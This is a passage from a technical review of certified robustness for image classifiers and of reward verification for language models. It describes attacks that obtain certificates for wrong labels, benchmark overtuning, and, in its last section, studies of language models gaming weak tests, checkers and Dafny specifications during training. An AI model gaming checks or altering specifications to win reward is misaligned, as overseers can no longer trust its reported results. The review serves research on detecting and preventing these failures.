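Avoiding this choice would require a measure of distance that places any two images of the same class closer together than any two images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task. With such a measure and one labelled example of each class, a program could label every new image correctly by picking the nearest example.

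The argument is stronger for large radii than for small ones. The error is unavoidable above ε*(x), but below it, other kinds of training could still keep the network from mislabeling the harmless change. So the argument rules out complete robustness from a single pixel distance, but it doesn't show that robustness at a small radius is useless or harmful.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme case of a classifier that assigns every image the same label, so no perturbation can change its answer. The paper also describes a more realistic classifier that first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Most perturbations of an MNIST digit don't affect this classifier because they don't push any pixel across the threshold. But someone could draw the extra strokes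 of a 4 over a 1 at a brightness of 0.4. People would see a 4, but thresholding would produce the same black-and-white image as before.

Neither kind of attack finds every error. Jacobsen and colleagues show this with points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, of radius 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell the spheres apart by a point's distance from the centre, but it ignores ten of the dimensions. An attacker can therefore move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only those ten dimensions, and the classifier's label will stay the same. An ordinary attack finds only the other error, in which a point stays on the outer sphere but so much of its length moves into the ignored dimensions that the classifier places it on the inner sphere.

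### Stronger robust training made the problem worse

Tramèr and colleagues also compared networks on the altered digits that had changed people's labels. At ε = 0.3, a network with no robust training agreed with people on 33% of these digits, and a PGD-trained network agreed on none. At ε = 0.4, the two networks agreed with people on 51% and 16%. Agreement is higher at the larger radius because a bigger change is more likely to alter the network's answer too. These percentages are rough because they come from a few dozen digits at most.

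In a second experiment, Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with PGD at radii from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people again fell as the training radius rose. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. The harm also extended beyond the training radius, whereas robustness to PGD mostly does not. A network trained at ε = 0.2 was more vulnerable than an undefended one to changes of 0.3 or more.

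A network can ignore such visible changes and still classify ordinary digits accurately because MNIST contains only tidy, centred digits. In such images, features that have little to do with a digit's identity can still predict it. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 predicts fairly well whether a digit is an 8, and this number is hard to alter at ε = 0.4.

Tramèr and colleagues analyse a simple model of this. Suppose the true label is the sign of a feature x₁, which is either ½ or −½. A second feature, x₂, is either 1 or −1, and its sign matches the label in 99% of the data. Changing x₁ by slightly more than 0.5 can reverse the true label, but changing x₂ by 0.99 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only x₂ therefore has a robust accuracy of 99% at ε = 0.99, even though the perturbation has changed the true label of many inputs counted as correct. A classifier that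 uses x₁ always predicts the true label, but its robust accuracy at that radius is zero.

If the specification includes input changes that alter the true label, training can favour the wrong classifier even with a perfect verifier. Robust accuracy on the test set doesn't reveal the mistake, because it is calculated using the original label throughout the specified region.

### Do natural images have the same problem?

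The experiments used only MNIST, and the usual radii for photographs are probably small enough to avoid most of this problem. Most certified training uses 2/255 or 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, and that changes of 32/255 can turn one class into another. Some researchers have tried to train CIFAR-10 networks to be robust at 32/255, which Tramèr and colleagues suspect is already too large.

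A pattern of 16/255 can make a picture of a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and ImageNet has classes for both cats and shower curtains. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of Euclidean length 19, while random noise of the same length was imperceptible. A classifier should change its label for the first change but not the second, and no limit on length can separate them. However, 19 is far larger than the radius of 0.5 that Cohen and colleagues certified on ImageNet. Photographs with small objects are more at risk, because hiding a small object takes a smaller change.

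For photographs, the more immediate problem is that many harmless-looking changes lie outside the certified region.

### Certificates for wrong labels

Certified accuracy counts only images that the network labels correctly, but a system in use has no correct label to compare with. It can only label the image it receives and check whether nearby images get the same label. If someone has already altered the image, the certificate applies to images near the altered one.

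*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced the Shadow Attack, which looks for an altered image that has both a wrong label and a certificate. If the original and altered images have certificates of radius ε for different labels, their certified regions can't overlap, so the images must be more than 2ε apart. At ε = 8/255, at least one pixel has to change by more than 16/255.

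The attack therefore replaces the limit on the size of the change with penalties for making it noticeable. For a wrong class ȳ, it looks for the change δ that minimises

L(x + δ, ȳ) + λ_c · C(δ) + λ_tv · TV(δ) + λ_s · Dissim(δ)

C penalises changes in average colour. TV, the total variation, keeps the change smooth by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. Dissim penalises changing red, green and blue by different amounts. The λs weight these penalties. The result often looks like a soft shadow over the picture.

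To attack networks trained with CROWN-IBP, Ghiasi and colleagues used the networks' own certified training loss for L, with ȳ in place of the correct class. Training had adjusted the weights to obtain certificates for correct labels, and the attack adjusted the image to obtain one for a wrong label. These are the average results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

| Networks | Ordinary images with a correct label and a certificate | Attacked images with a wrong label and a certificate |
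|---|---|---|
| Nine small networks | 27.9% | 33.1% |
| Eight large networks | 28.8% | 32.7% |

The attack obtained certificates for wrong labels slightly more often than ordinary images received them for correct ones. A certificate from these networks is therefore poor evidence that a label is right if someone may have altered the image. At ε = 2/255, roughly 15% of attacked images received a certificate according to the paper's text, but the table implies 46% for the small networks and 50% for the large ones.

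Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked randomised smoothing, by making the network give the same wrong label to hundreds of noisy copies of an image. On CIFAR-10, the average certified radius was larger for attacked images than for ordinary ones at every noise level (0.65 compared with 0.47 at σ = 0.5). On ImageNet, the attack did clearly worse at higher noise levels. At σ = 0.5, the average radius was 0.38 for attacked images and 0.61 for ordinary ones. To save computation, they tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes on ImageNet.

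They use example pictures, not a study of human viewers, to support their claim that the changes are hard to notice. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make the changes smaller. Its attack, GhostCert, alters only the parts of a picture that matter most to the network, and follows the outlines of objects so that the edges of the altered area are less obvious.

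In one example, the original ImageNet photograph had a certified radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack changed the photograph by a Euclidean distance of 13.28 and produced a wrong label with a radius of 1.14. GhostCert obtained a radius of 1.23 with a change of 4. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, that change would alter each value by fewer than three brightness levels, although GhostCert concentrates it in some areas.

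GhostCert also worked on stronger defences. Against a smoothed ensemble of three networks at σ = 0.25, it caused a wrong label for nearly every image, compared with about 40% for the Shadow Attack. The most resistant defence was DensePure, which removes noise with a diffusion model before classifying the image. GhostCert still succeeded against it on 30% to 100% of images at the same noise level, depending on how large a change Vo and colleagues allowed. In a survey, people judged GhostCert's images more natural than the Shadow Attack's 58% to 74% of the time, but this does not show that viewers would fail to notice the changes.

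### Certificates that help an attacker

A certificate also contains information that an attacker can use. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, built an attack that finds small counterexamples by using certificates in two stages:

1. Starting from the original image, it moves towards the boundary with another class. Each certificate rules out counterexamples within some radius, so the next step goes just beyond it.
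2. Once the label is wrong, the altered image has a certificate of its own. The attack can move back towards the original by almost that radius without losing the wrong label, and it repeats this to shrink the change.

They tested the attack on classifiers with randomised smoothing. The table gives their results at σ = 0.5, where the median size covers successful attacks only:

| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Median size (Euclidean) | Time per image |
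|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | with certificates | 90% | 2.02 | 0.34 s |
| | PGD | 91% | 2.17 | 2.04 s |
| CIFAR-10 | with certificates | 91% | 0.83 | 0.53 s |
| | PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 2.17 s |
| ImageNet | with certificates | 63% | 1.14 | 4.49 s |
| | PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 51.46 s |

Using the certificates reduced the size of the attack's change by 7% on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, at almost the same success rate. The improvement on ImageNet looks much larger, but the attack failed on more images there. If it failed mainly on the hardest ones, the median overstates the improvement. Cullen and colleagues also tested the method on a network certified with IBP, but only on MNIST.

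All of these counterexamples are outside the certified regions, so none of the certificates is false. Cullen and colleagues still recommend keeping certificates secret, along with the class probabilities from which an attacker could reconstruct them. This would help only against attackers who don't have the network's weights, since anyone with the weights can compute the certificates. Even without them, an attacker might train a substitute network to imitate the original.

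The attack is also useful to defenders, because it shows how much larger a certificate could be. On CIFAR-10, the counterexamples it found were typically 56% further away than the certified radius, so the nearest counterexample is somewhere between those two distances.

### Changes of other kinds

A certificate for one norm usually implies only a little about others. A perturbation of Euclidean length 8/255 can't change any pixel value by more than 8/255, so an L-infinity certificate at that radius covers it. But this Euclidean region is tiny, because changing a single colour value by eight brightness levels reaches its edge. The networks may be more robust than the certificate implies, though the *Auto-ART* tests found large gaps between norms in adversarially trained models.

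Excessive invariance, however, can carry over from one norm to another. Tramèr and colleagues also altered digits by changing about 25 pixels on average, each by any amount. People agreed on a new label for 55 of 100 digits. An undefended network agreed with people on 80% of the successful changes, compared with 56% for a network trained with PGD on L-infinity perturbations and 27% for one trained on Euclidean perturbations.

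Many ordinary changes to an image are large in every pixel norm. Ghiasi and colleagues give the example of a colour photograph turned grey, which people recognise easily but a network may mislabel. Small rotations can also change many pixels by large amounts. An attacker who can make such changes has no reason to stay within the bound that the defender certified.

### How far the remedies go

Defenders of certification can fairly reply that a certificate guarantees only what its specification states. Tramèr and colleagues call the proof for the MNIST network mathematically correct, and the other three teams behind these attacks also accept that the certificates remain valid. This defends the mathematics of certification, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether to trust a label. Cullen and colleagues worry that people unfamiliar with these limits will take a certificate as a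 sign of security.

A smaller radius would prevent the MNIST failure by keeping digits with a new meaning out of certified regions. But the safe radius differs between images, so a single radius has to be small enough for the image whose meaning is easiest to change. Reducing the radius also leaves more changes outside the certified region, which makes attacks like GhostCert easier. Enlarging it to stop those attacks would let digits with a new meaning back into certified regions.

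Data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of its images, partly helps. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks on digits that an adversary had slightly rotated and shifted before adding the usual perturbation. These networks agreed with people more often than those trained on perturbations alone, but at large radii they still did worse than an undefended network. The test may have favoured this remedy, because the invariance attack used similar rotations and shifts to make its images.

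Richer specifications can cover more realistic attacks that a pixel norm leaves out, such as the patch attacks that Chiang and colleagues studied. They trained against IBP bounds, and the robustness transferred surprisingly well to patches of other shapes. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, then replaced the interval bounds with a version of smoothing that needs no random sampling. This raised certified accuracy for 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10 from at most 30.3% to 57.6%, and clean accuracy from 47.8% to 83.8%.

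The same two researchers also certified robustness under the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness has to move between pixels, and how far, to turn one image into another. Shifting a thin line sideways by one pixel is a small change by this measure, even though the affected pixels change a lot. Researchers have also adapted smoothing to rotation, blur, brightness and contrast.

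A specification can also limit several things at once. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* (2026) does this for attacks that tamper with the training data. It describes every combination of attack limits under which the prediction stays the same, rather than a single radius, because allowing more of one kind of tampering may reduce how much of another can be allowed.

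None of these specifications captures everything people mean by "the same picture", and the result of Tramèr and colleagues implies that a perfect one would be as hard to write as a perfect classifier. Certifying more kinds of change still narrows an attacker's options. But certifying each change separately doesn't cover combinations, such as a slight rotation together with a change in brightness. The specification has to include those too.

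## How much reported progress is tuning to the benchmark?

Researchers compare certified training methods on a handful of standard problems and tune each method's settings to do well on them. When two studies gave old and new methods equal tuning, most of the differences at large radii disappeared. At small radii the newer methods still clearly outperformed plain IBP, although some older methods did much better than their published results. The scores probably also overstate how well the networks would do on new images, because researchers often choose the settings using the test images.

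### The standard benchmark

Most recent papers use MNIST at ε = 0.1 or 0.3, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 or 8/255, and TinyImageNet at 1/255. The network is usually CNN7, which has five convolutional layers, two fully connected ones and over 10 million weights. After training, a complete verifier runs for up to 1,000 seconds on each test image, and the researchers report clean accuracy and certified accuracy.

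Raising either clean or certified accuracy usually lowers the other. With MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues obtained one network with 58.8% clean and 32.6% certified accuracy, another with 55.0% and 34.7%, and a third with 51.9% and 35.7%. A paper normally reports only one such result, so the ranking of two methods can depend on which trade-off each paper chose. *CTBENCH* tuned for certified accuracy alone, while the paper that introduced MTL-IBP tuned for the sum of clean and certified accuracy. Most papers do not disclose what they tuned for.

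### Equal tuning for older methods

Mao and colleagues built *CTBENCH* because papers often copied the scores of older methods from earlier publications, even when the verifier and time limit differed. Those scores were also the best of three training runs. *CTBENCH* puts six certified training methods into one library, with the same network and verifier, and tunes each method's settings.

The library also fixes errors in earlier code's batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values using averages over a batch of images. In some of that code, these averages changed partway through a training step, so the ordinary loss and the robust loss were computed on slightly different networks.

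The table compares the published certified accuracy of IBP and MTL-IBP with the *CTBENCH* results:

| Setting | IBP, published | IBP, retuned | MTL-IBP, published | MTL-IBP, retuned | MTL-IBP's lead, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 93.10% | 93.80% | 93.62% | 93.90% | 0.52, then 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 52.85% | 55.99% | 63.24% | 64.41% | 10.39, then 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 34.97% | 35.28% | 35.44% | 35.41% | 0.47, then 0.13 |
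| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 17.87% | 19.82% | 26.09% | 27.73% | 8.22, then 7.91 |

After retuning, MTL-IBP keeps most of its lead at the two small radii, but its already small lead at the larger ones mostly disappears. Mao and colleagues measure the change on MNIST by the share of images left without a proof. This share was 8.15% larger for IBP than for the best newer method in the published results, but only 2.48% larger after retuning.

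Even the remaining differences at large radii may be due to chance. Over three training runs on MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP and MTL-IBP both averaged 93.82%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, IBP averaged 34.99% and MTL-IBP averaged 35.23%, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.18 points respectively.

These repeated runs also suggest that the search favoured settings that happened to suit one run. In nine of the twelve combinations of method and radius on CIFAR-10, the three-run average was below the headline figure, by up to 0.7 points.

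Programming details can matter as much as the choice of method. On a smaller, five-layer network, MTL-IBP beat IBP by 9.6 points with an earlier codebase (91.45% against 81.81%), but IBP was 0.4 points ahead with the *CTBENCH* code (92.88% against 92.49%). For CNN7 on MNIST at ε = 0.3, however, most of IBP's gain came from tuning. The new code with the old settings gave 93.18%, and better settings raised this to 93.80%.

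### Shared mistakes and corrupted images

The six methods largely succeed and fail on the same images. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the verifier proved robustness for all six networks on 9,180 of the 10,000 test images, and for none of them on 452. If the networks had failed independently, the expected numbers would have been 6,816 and 0. Only the other 368 images affect the ranking of the methods. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, all six networks succeeded on 2,268 images and none did on 5,206, compared with an expected 18 and 766 under independence.

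Some overlap is unsurprising, since some images are hard for any classifier. Mao and colleagues suggest that each image may have its own level of difficulty, and that training on easier images first might help. The verifier does not seem to cause the overlap. They ran two complete verifiers on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, and the results differed on only 15 of 10,000 images, though both verifiers rely on similar principles.

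They also tested the networks on corrupted versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with changes such as blur, noise and altered brightness that none of the networks had trained on. Compared with ordinary training, certified training generally helped with local changes such as blur, noise and pixelation, but not with changes to the brightness or contrast of the whole image. Networks with higher certified accuracy did not reliably do better on corrupted images.

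These results are ratios of accuracy on corrupted images to accuracy on clean images, so they can make a network with low clean accuracy look better than it is. An ordinary CNN7 classifies 91.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 54.3% for the MTL-IBP network at ε = 8/255. The ordinary network could lose a third of its accuracy on corrupted images and still be more accurate than the MTL-IBP network is on clean ones.

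### Comparing whole trade-offs

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos argue that researchers should compare methods by their Pareto fronts instead of by single results. A result is on the front if no other result is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one.

To find these fronts, Kaulen and colleagues ran an automated search three times for each method and benchmark, with 100 trials per run. Each trial trains a network with one combination of 12 to 14 settings, such as the learning rate, the training radius and the weight on the bounds. After ten random trials, a statistical model predicts both accuracies for untried combinations, and the search picks the one expected to extend the front most.

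Complete verification of every network would take too long, so the search scored networks with quick, incomplete verifiers. α,β-CROWN then verified a selection of networks from the final front. The quick scores usually ranked networks in roughly the right order. But for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the rank correlation was only 0.33, so the search may have missed better settings there.

For each method, the table gives clean and certified accuracy from *CTBENCH*, followed by a comparable or better result from the new front:

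| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 → 69.2 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 → 51.0 / 35.4 | 26.8 / 19.8 → 32.1 / 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6 / 57.1 → 76.3 / 60.9 | 48.3 / 32.6 → 52.5 / 34.4 | 28.4 / 22.1 → 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 → 80.2 / 64.4 | 52.7 / 35.3 → 56.1 / 34.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 → 42.1 / 27.4 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 → 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.3 / 35.4 → 54.2 / 35.3 | 36.0 / 27.7 → 39.8 / 30.7 |

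CROWN-IBP, from 2019, improved most on CIFAR-10 at the small radius. Kaulen and colleagues say it gained nearly six points of clean accuracy over the best earlier results. Their table shows gains of 5.3 points in clean accuracy and 5.9 in certified accuracy over the original paper. One reason is that later studies had dropped the ordinary loss from IBP and CROWN-IBP training, and keeping some of it gave better trade-offs in the search.

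At ε = 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP contribute to the combined front. SABR is better for high clean accuracy, while MTL-IBP is slightly better at the highest certified accuracies. At ε = 8/255, all four methods contribute, and the older two are best when clean accuracy matters more. The highest certified accuracy at this radius is 35.7% with MTL-IBP, compared with 35.4% for IBP, which dates from 2018. This 0.3-point difference is below the 0.5 points that Kaulen and colleagues use as their threshold for significance, and they conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

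Their retuning raised MTL-IBP's certified accuracy on TinyImageNet by almost three points. This complicates Melis and colleagues' claim that AD-CERT is state of the art on several benchmarks, because a new method has to beat the retuned versions of older ones, not just their published scores. A fair comparison would also require a similar tuning search for AD-CERT.

### Choosing settings on the test set

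Machine learning researchers ordinarily choose settings on a separate validation set and use the test set only for the final measurement. Kaulen and colleagues found that certified training papers commonly tune on the test set instead, and give *CTBENCH* as an example.

A simple calculation shows why this inflates scores. Suppose 100 different settings would all give 35% certified accuracy on an unlimited supply of images. On 10,000 test images, chance gives each score a standard deviation of

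√(0.35 × 0.65 / 10,000) = 0.0048, or 0.48 percentage points

If the scores varied independently, the best of the 100 would be about 1.2 points too high on average, which is more than the difference between IBP and the best method at ε = 8/255. The real effect should be smaller, because networks that share most of their mistakes have scores that rise and fall together.

To measure the effect, Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for validation. Tuning on the test set gave a strictly better front for every method at ε = 2/255, and a better one in almost all cases at ε = 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these networks generalise. Some of the gap may come from having fewer images to train on, unless the final networks were trained on the validation images too.

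Their own main results come from tuning on the test set, a practice they call "clearly problematic" but kept so the results could be compared with earlier work. The improved figures in the table above are therefore probably too high as well.

The practice continues in *BernBRS* (2026), which is mainly about computing the states from which a system can reach a given region but also trains some image classifiers with IBP. After each pass through the training data, *BernBRS* raises or lowers the training radius according to certified accuracy on 2,000 test images. It keeps the version of the network with the best test accuracy among those eligible. The test images therefore influence the training itself as well as the choice of settings.

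### Average certified radius

In randomised smoothing, the score itself can encourage the wrong kind of improvement. The certified radius, R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), grows with p_A, the share of an image's noisy copies that get the most common label. Many papers summarise a classifier by its average certified radius (ACR):

ACR = average over test images of { R if the label is correct, 0 otherwise }

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reviews 13 papers from leading conferences. Ten customised the network and claimed state-of-the-art results. Seven of those ten based the claim on average certified radius (ACR) without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

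The formula gives most weight to images that are already easy, because R rises more steeply as p_A approaches 1. With σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius by about 0.7. On a hard image, p_A for the correct class would have to rise from 0 to 0.76 for the same gain. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.45 would add nothing, because the method certifies nothing when p_A is below one half.

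Suppose half of the test images show cats and half show dogs, and the noise has σ = 1. One network correctly classifies 90% of the noisy copies of each image. Another always answers "cat". With the usual 100,000 noisy copies per image, the first network has a certified radius of about 1.3 on every image, so its average certified radius (ACR) is also about 1.3. The second has the maximum radius of 3.8 on cats and zero on dogs, so it gets a higher ACR, 1.9, even though it ignores its input.

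Sun and colleagues prove that the ACR of such a constant classifier can grow without limit as the number of copies increases. The number of copies can also change the ranking. The constant classifier leads 0.565 to 0.544 with 50 copies, trails 0.750 to 0.756 with 100, and leads again 0.913 to 0.909 with 200.

To test whether neglecting hard images was enough to match published progress, they started from the basic method, which trains on images with random noise. Partway through training, they discarded the images with low p_A. They then showed the network the easiest remaining images more often and searched for noise that would still fool it on them. At σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, this discarded 42% of the training images. The table compares the result with the basic method and with CAT-RS, the earlier method with the highest ACR:

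| Training | ACR | Certified at radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise only | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 19.3% |
| Hard images discarded | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 20.6% |

Discarding hard images gave the highest ACR, but the network's accuracy was 9.5 percentage points lower than the basic method's. The gains at larger radii are real, as Sun and colleagues accept, but ACR doesn't show the accuracy lost on harder images. They give the example of a face recognition system that scores well but never learns to recognise certain people.

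Some papers still use a version of ACR that leaves out misclassified images instead of counting them as zero. A classifier can then improve its average by getting its least robust images wrong. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) uses this version for classifiers that first predict concepts a person can understand and then use these to choose a label. When the noise flipped concepts more often, accuracy could fall while the average radius rose, so the paper treats the two as separate measures.

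### What remains valid

A sound verifier's proof holds for its image even if researchers used that image to choose the network's settings. A certified accuracy of 35% on the test set is also still correct. But tuning to the benchmark makes that figure a less reliable estimate of certified accuracy on new images, and a less reliable way to rank methods.

Large differences are more trustworthy than small ones. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 was more than eight points above IBP's in both *CTBENCH* and the 2026 study, far more than the variation between training runs. At ε = 8/255, a new method that leads by a few tenths of a point may have no real advantage.

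### Fairer comparisons

Kaulen and colleagues propose that researchers compare whole fronts and give every method the same search budget. Choosing settings on validation images would remove the most obvious source of inflated scores. Averaging several training runs for each setting during the search would also help, but they think it would take too much computation. When they retrained the networks on their fronts with three random seeds, they found that some settings had scored well by chance and no longer belonged there.

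Shorter time limits for the verifier could offset part of the computation needed for a full comparison. For SABR on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, verifying the selected networks took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, but 227 hours with a limit of 100 seconds. Certified accuracy was somewhat lower with the shorter limit, but most of the same settings still came out best. Reducing the number of trials did more harm than shortening the time limit. Even so, a full comparison needs a large computing cluster, which could exclude smaller research groups.

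For randomised smoothing, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting either the best certified accuracy at each radius or the full distribution of p_A over the test images. With the distribution, a reader can work out certified accuracy for other numbers of noisy copies without running the network again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1.0, 100 copies and 99% confidence requires a p_A of at least 0.81, which their network reaches on 31.6% of CIFAR-10 test images. When distributions are compared, one network is clearly better only if it has more images above every threshold from 0.5 to 1, so many comparisons will have no overall winner.

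A validation set can keep a single study from tuning to the test set, but it doesn't prevent selection across studies. Researchers have used the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for years, and they tend to publish and build on methods that do well on them. Testing existing networks on newly collected images of the same kind would help estimate how much this selection has inflated their scores.

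## Do language models overfit the tests and proof checkers they are trained against?

They can, but how much they do so varies widely. In one 2026 experiment, a language model trained on weak tests earned reward for many wrong programs, yet did almost as well on new tasks as a copy trained on much stronger tests. In another, a model increasingly gave answers that passed only the weak checker used in its training. Proof checkers rule out some of these errors, but only if the formal statement captures what people want and the model can't change it.

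### Checking outputs instead of the network

The training loop resembles counterexample-guided training. The model writes a program or a proof, a checker accepts or rejects it, and the result becomes a reward or a new training example. The version with rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In a common algorithm, GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each task, and an attempt with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

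Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a pass gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets 0, and two of eight attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. A wrong program that passes has the same advantage as a correct one. If all eight attempts fail, the model learns nothing from the task.

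The verifiers in earlier sections analysed the network itself, so a proof covered every input in a region. Tests and proof checkers check only one of the model's outputs at a time. Even a proof that a program is correct for all its inputs does not cover the next program the model writes. The model's performance on new tasks depends on generalisation, just like a classifier's robustness around new images. But a user can run the checker again on each new program if someone has written a specification for it.

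RLVR also provides less direct feedback than certified training, which can follow the gradient of a bound. RLVR can only reward answers that the model produces, so a weakness in the checker affects training only if the model sometimes gives an answer that benefits from it.

### What each checker can miss

| Checker | What acceptance establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | The program gives the expected outputs on the tested inputs | Errors on all other inputs |
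| Proof checker | The program satisfies the formal statement | Requirements that the statement leaves out |
| Learned grader | Another neural network judged the answer to be correct | Anything that this network gets wrong |

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give a simple specification for a program that looks for a number x in a list a. The position i that it returns must meet three conditions:

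0 ≤ i ≤ length of a

if i < length of a, then a[i] = x

a[k] ≠ x for every k < i

Suppose a program must search a list for x and return the length of the list if x is absent. If the specification doesn't require x to be absent whenever the program returns the length, a program that always returns the length would satisfy it, and a sound verifier would prove that program correct even though it never looks for x. Testing the program on any list that contains x would expose the mistake. But a test suite could miss a program that fails only on very long lists, while the verifier would reject that program.

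Learned graders can judge answers that have no formal specification, but a model can learn to exploit their errors during training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared the training reward on mathematics problems with scores from a stronger model, GPT-4o, which judged answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The scores GPT-4o gave fell steeply towards the end of training, which showed that the model being trained was exploiting the grader. GPT-4o is also a learned grader, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a comparison with a proof would be.

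### Training on weak tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on the same 250 short Python tasks. One copy earned reward for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a different set of about 105 per task. Zhang trained each version five times for 400 steps, then measured both on 292 new tasks, using the larger test sets.

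The copy trained on weak tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the copy trained on stronger tests. On the new tasks it was only 0.20 points behind, and the 95% upper limit on that gap was 0.75 points. Both copies had improved on the original model, so the weak tests mainly exaggerated progress during training. The stronger tests avoided this exaggeration but added little ability.

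Zhang also examined all 2,821 programs that earned reward from the original tests but failed the larger set. About 48% were definitely wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as a mistake in the larger set or an input that the task did not allow.

The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. Training seems to have rewarded existing errors without teaching the model to look for new ones. This made the problem predictable. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task before training and measured how many of the programs that passed the weak tests failed the stronger ones. These measurements had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of reward that later went to such programs. Results were broadly similar for two other model families, but all three models were small, and larger models or longer training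 could behave differently.

### A shortcut that grew during training

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect on a logic task. The model has to find a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A weak checker tests only whether the answer labels the given trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains by name also passes. A stricter checker first renames all the trains and cars, so that a list of names fails but a general rule still works.

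They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one against each checker, and scored both copies with both checkers. For the copy trained against the weak checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The weak checker's score then kept rising while the stricter one's levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points out of a possible 10 by the end. For the copy trained against the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero throughout. As in catastrophic overfitting, the score used for training did not reveal the failure.

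The two experiments' results may differ because listing names works on every train task, so rewarding it on one task makes it more likely on the next. Zhang's wrong programs had less in common. On the task with the largest persistent group of them, all 55 that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different. A shortcut can also start out rare. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), about 1.2% of the examples in an earlier training stage demonstrated one, and this was enough for test-based reward to rise later while true correctness collapsed.

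### Training against proof checkers

Proof checkers cover the inputs that tests leave out, but a model can still exploit a weak specification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open models to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan found that the models were exploiting specifications too weak to require the intended solution.

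After removing these tasks, Tan trained a model that could revise its programs in response to the verifier, and the share of verified programs rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The tasks and the training method both changed, so comparing the two results does not show how much of the first gain was false.

The risk is greater when the model also writes the specification. *Re:Form* (2025) reports that a model earned reward with specifications so weak they were trivial to satisfy. The paper added a reward for stronger specifications, which the Dafny verifier can identify by checking whether one specification implies another. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for specifications that require nothing.

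Ma and colleagues fixed the specification in advance and rejected any program that altered it. Their reward also gives partial credit for unfinished proofs. The verifier splits a proof into smaller statements, called obligations, and the reward uses a weighted average over the different types:

Ω = (sum over types c of w_c · r_c) / (sum over types c of w_c)

Here r_c is the share of obligations of type c that the verifier could prove, and w_c is that type's weight. When the model has to write code, conditions on the final result have weight 1, and safety checks, such as staying within a list, have weight 0.5. A program that meets one of two result conditions and three of four safety checks scores (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75) / 1.5 = 0.58. A failed attempt still provides useful feedback, as a bound does in certified training.

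A complete proof earns a bonus of 2 points. A program that changes the specification loses 1 point and gets no bonus. A program that makes the verifier assume what it should prove loses 3 points. An honest partial attempt therefore never scores lower than either of these programs. The number of obligations depends only on the task, so the model can't raise its score by adding easy ones.

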